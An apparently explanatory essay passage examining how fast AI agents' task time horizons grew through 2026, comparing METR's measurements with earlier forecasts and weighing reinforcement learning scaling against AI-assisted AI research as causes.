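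Naam discusses an objection about impossible tasks, which matters particularly for the 80% horizon. If one delegated task in ten is impossible because the idea is bad or some information is missing, an agent needs to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. An agent could therefore be very reliable on feasible tasks and still have a short 80% horizon. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but a company's daily work isn't filtered this way.

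OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. This would explain the whole rise from 23% to 46% only if they had stopped delegating half of their March tasks, all of them ones the agents failed, which seems unlikely. The change in tasks could instead hide progress, because people tend to delegate harder work as agents get better.

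OpenAI's agents are clearly less capable on ordinary research work than a casual reader of METR's chart would expect. But the figures begin in March 2026, long after reasoning models arrived, so they can't show whether growth on this work sped up in 2024. They also don't show that growth on this work was slower than growth in METR's horizon during 2026, because the 50% horizon's doubling time of three and a half to five months overlaps with METR's latest interval.

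### When the boost should have run out

The expected slowdown can be estimated roughly from figures for earlier models. From o1 to o3, each doubling of reinforcement learning compute came with at most 0.37 doublings of the horizon. If that compute grows tenfold every four months, or doubles every 37 days, it would double the horizon at most once every 100 days.

Suppose that reinforcement learning compute can then grow only as fast as the largest training runs, about fivefold a year, or one doubling every 157 days. Its contribution falls to one horizon doubling every 424 days. Larger pretraining runs, at the rate seen between GPT-2 and GPT-4, would add one every 314 days. Added together, these rates give one doubling every 180 days:

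1/424 + 1/314 ≈ 1/180

The doubling time should therefore lengthen from a little over three months to about six. The inputs are imprecise, and the rate for pretraining includes gains from years of better algorithms, but any similar numbers give a substantial slowdown. The slowdown should also have begun fairly soon, since by mid-2025 reinforcement learning already used about 10% as much compute as pretraining for o3 and perhaps 100% as much for Grok 4.

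Several people made similar forecasts before the 2026 results came in. In October 2025, Ord argued that reinforcement learning compute had nearly caught up with pretraining compute and would soon be too expensive to keep multiplying, which would remove one of the main sources of recent gains. After GPT-5, Greenblatt forecast a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years, close to the 180 days calculated above.

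Shortly after METR released TH1.1, another forecaster thought horizons were doubling every three and a half months. The forecaster guessed that growth would slow during 2026 and return to seven-month doublings by 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of computing budgets. Even if the speed-up were temporary, two years of it would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied, or two years ahead of it.

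Cotra's January 2026 forecast rested mainly on the long-run trend, not on any argument about compute. Its median time horizon for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 was already halfway to the median in February.

### METR's result of November 2026

METR measured recent models on the combined tasks of TH1.1 and TH2. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the models' time horizons doubled every 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9 months). That is about tenfold growth a year, with an interval from 5.5-fold to more than 50-fold. Doubling every seven months would give 3.3-fold growth a year, which is well outside that interval.

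The predicted doubling time of six months is also outside the interval, so the fast growth lasted longer than the simple version of the reinforcement learning explanation implied. The result does not show a further acceleration, though, because METR's earlier doubling time for models since 2023, 131 days (about 4.3 months), is inside the new interval.

A doubling time is an average over a period, so a slowdown near the end may barely affect it. The horizon reached is a more direct check on the forecasts. Faisal reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or one working week. The table shows several projected paths from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a TH1.1 horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

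| Path from November 2025 | Doubling time | Horizon on November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old trend | 212 days | 17 hours |
| Greenblatt's forecast | 170 days | 23 hours |
| Gradual slowdown over 2026 | 3.5 months, lengthening to 7 | 33 hours |
| No slowdown | 3.5 months | 56 hours |
| Reported in November | – | about 40 hours |

The old trend and the 170-day forecast both look too slow. A gradual slowdown could still fit, because it would have lowered the projected horizon by less than one doubling by November, and "about a working week" is too imprecise to show a difference that small. GPT-6 Astra came out before METR published its results, so all the projections for its release date would be somewhat lower, which makes the slow ones fit worse.

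Cotra's January forecast was more accurate than expected in March. Forty hours is about its 80th percentile, so it was too low but not absurd. The March guess of more than 100 hours by the end of the year looks too high so far, if the new tasks are similar enough to the old ones to compare. The very fast growth in the first ten weeks of the year turned out to be a poor guide to the rest of it.

The November result is substantial evidence against the theory that o3 was a one-time jump after which the old growth rate resumed. If horizons had doubled every seven months from o3's 121 minutes on TH1.1, they would have reached about 14 hours by late November 2026. Recent models reached nearly three times that. The 121 minutes already includes any jump o3 made, so explaining the difference requires at least one more jump.

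The main reason for caution is uncertainty about how long the longest tasks take people, since the human times in TH2 are mostly estimates. The horizon grew 7.5-fold, from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 40 hours. If METR had overestimated the length of week-long tasks by a factor of 2.3 compared with five-hour ones, the true growth would have been 3.3-fold, which is what the old trend implies for a year. By ErnestScribbler's figures, an error as large as the typical difference between people's times would be enough, but only if it affected the long tasks alone.

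Very long tasks may also be easier relative to their length than short ones. Cotra points out that a month-long project often divides into tickets and components, while several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without a matching advance in ability. Cotra doubts that projects can be fully split up this way, because dividing a six-month project well enough could itself take two months. To the extent that they can, fast growth at these lengths is weaker evidence about training than the same growth was at one hour.

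### AI help with AI research

In 2026, AI systems' speeding up of AI research also became an important new cause of progress, which complicates any test of the second prediction. From August to October, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff to examine how much the company's own AI systems were speeding up its research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

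METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence it could publish is based largely on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

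The earlier period in this comparison already includes the switch to reasoning models, so the finding is a second acceleration on top of the one in 2024 and 2025. METR attributed about 80% of this second acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the amount. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025.

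If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's help would have been roughly 1.2. On METR's central estimates, progress at Anthropic would therefore not have slowed even without that help. The returns to reinforcement learning could still have slowed without this showing in the data, but only if AI accounted for more than the whole acceleration or some other improvement made up the loss.

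This test is much weaker than the arithmetic makes it seem, because the 80% share rests on judgement and could easily be 60% or 110%. According to EconoTimes, METR also said the 1.9 may be too high, because Anthropic's models may have become fitted to the benchmarks and because the company's growth in the earlier period was comparatively slow, which makes any later pace look fast.

As with o3, the acceleration could also be partly a one-time jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), a commentary on METR's report, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump at Claude Mythos and an unchanged growth rate otherwise. But Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out, because they continue to rise after the jump.

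The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the chart several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well, but a jump alone does not. The fit can't determine how much of the gain to attribute to the jump and how much to the steeper slope, because there are so few points and some are probably versions of the same underlying model.

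The division matters for identifying the cause because dprkay treats Mythos as a new largest family of models, above Opus. If a larger pretraining run produced the step, then pretraining scale contributed visibly to frontier progress in 2026, after two years in which most record-setting models had used little more compute than GPT-4. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because compute can grow at its usual rate on average while a company saves it up for one unusually large model.

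METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, provides some direct evidence that better models speed up research. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The overall effect on progress should be smaller, because this was one task with an easily measured outcome, and research also includes choosing problems and waiting for experiments.

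AI also helps with pretraining, as well as reinforcement learning. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers discussed some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. Faster progress in late 2026 could therefore come from better pretraining, better reinforcement learning or more experiments per week, all with the help of agents.

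The earlier part of the record largely predates this complication. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, so the measure leaves out ordinary coding assistance, which was common well before February. Claude also supplied some of the ratings. Even so, AI is very unlikely to have driven growth from o1 to GPT-5 in the way METR thinks it drove growth at Anthropic in 2026.

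Few forecasters expected AI's help with research to matter so soon. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The forecaster who predicted a return to seven-month doublings had guessed that AI would double the pace of research inside companies once horizons reached about six months, in early 2028. METR's estimate of such a doubling in pace came more than a year before that date, when horizons were closer to a week. The slowdown forecasts may therefore have been right that the boost from reinforcement learning would fade, but missed that AI's help with research would replace it.

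Growth after late 2025 doesn't by itself show that reinforcement learning was still speeding up progress, or refute the prediction that its effect would fade, because AI agents also contributed to progress in 2026. If reinforcement learning made agents good enough to do research engineering, some of their contribution was a delayed result of that training, even if its direct returns had begun to fall.

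Data that would help separate these effects exists. METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says Anthropic gave it access to metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning and to the amount of training compute used for each. METR says Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.
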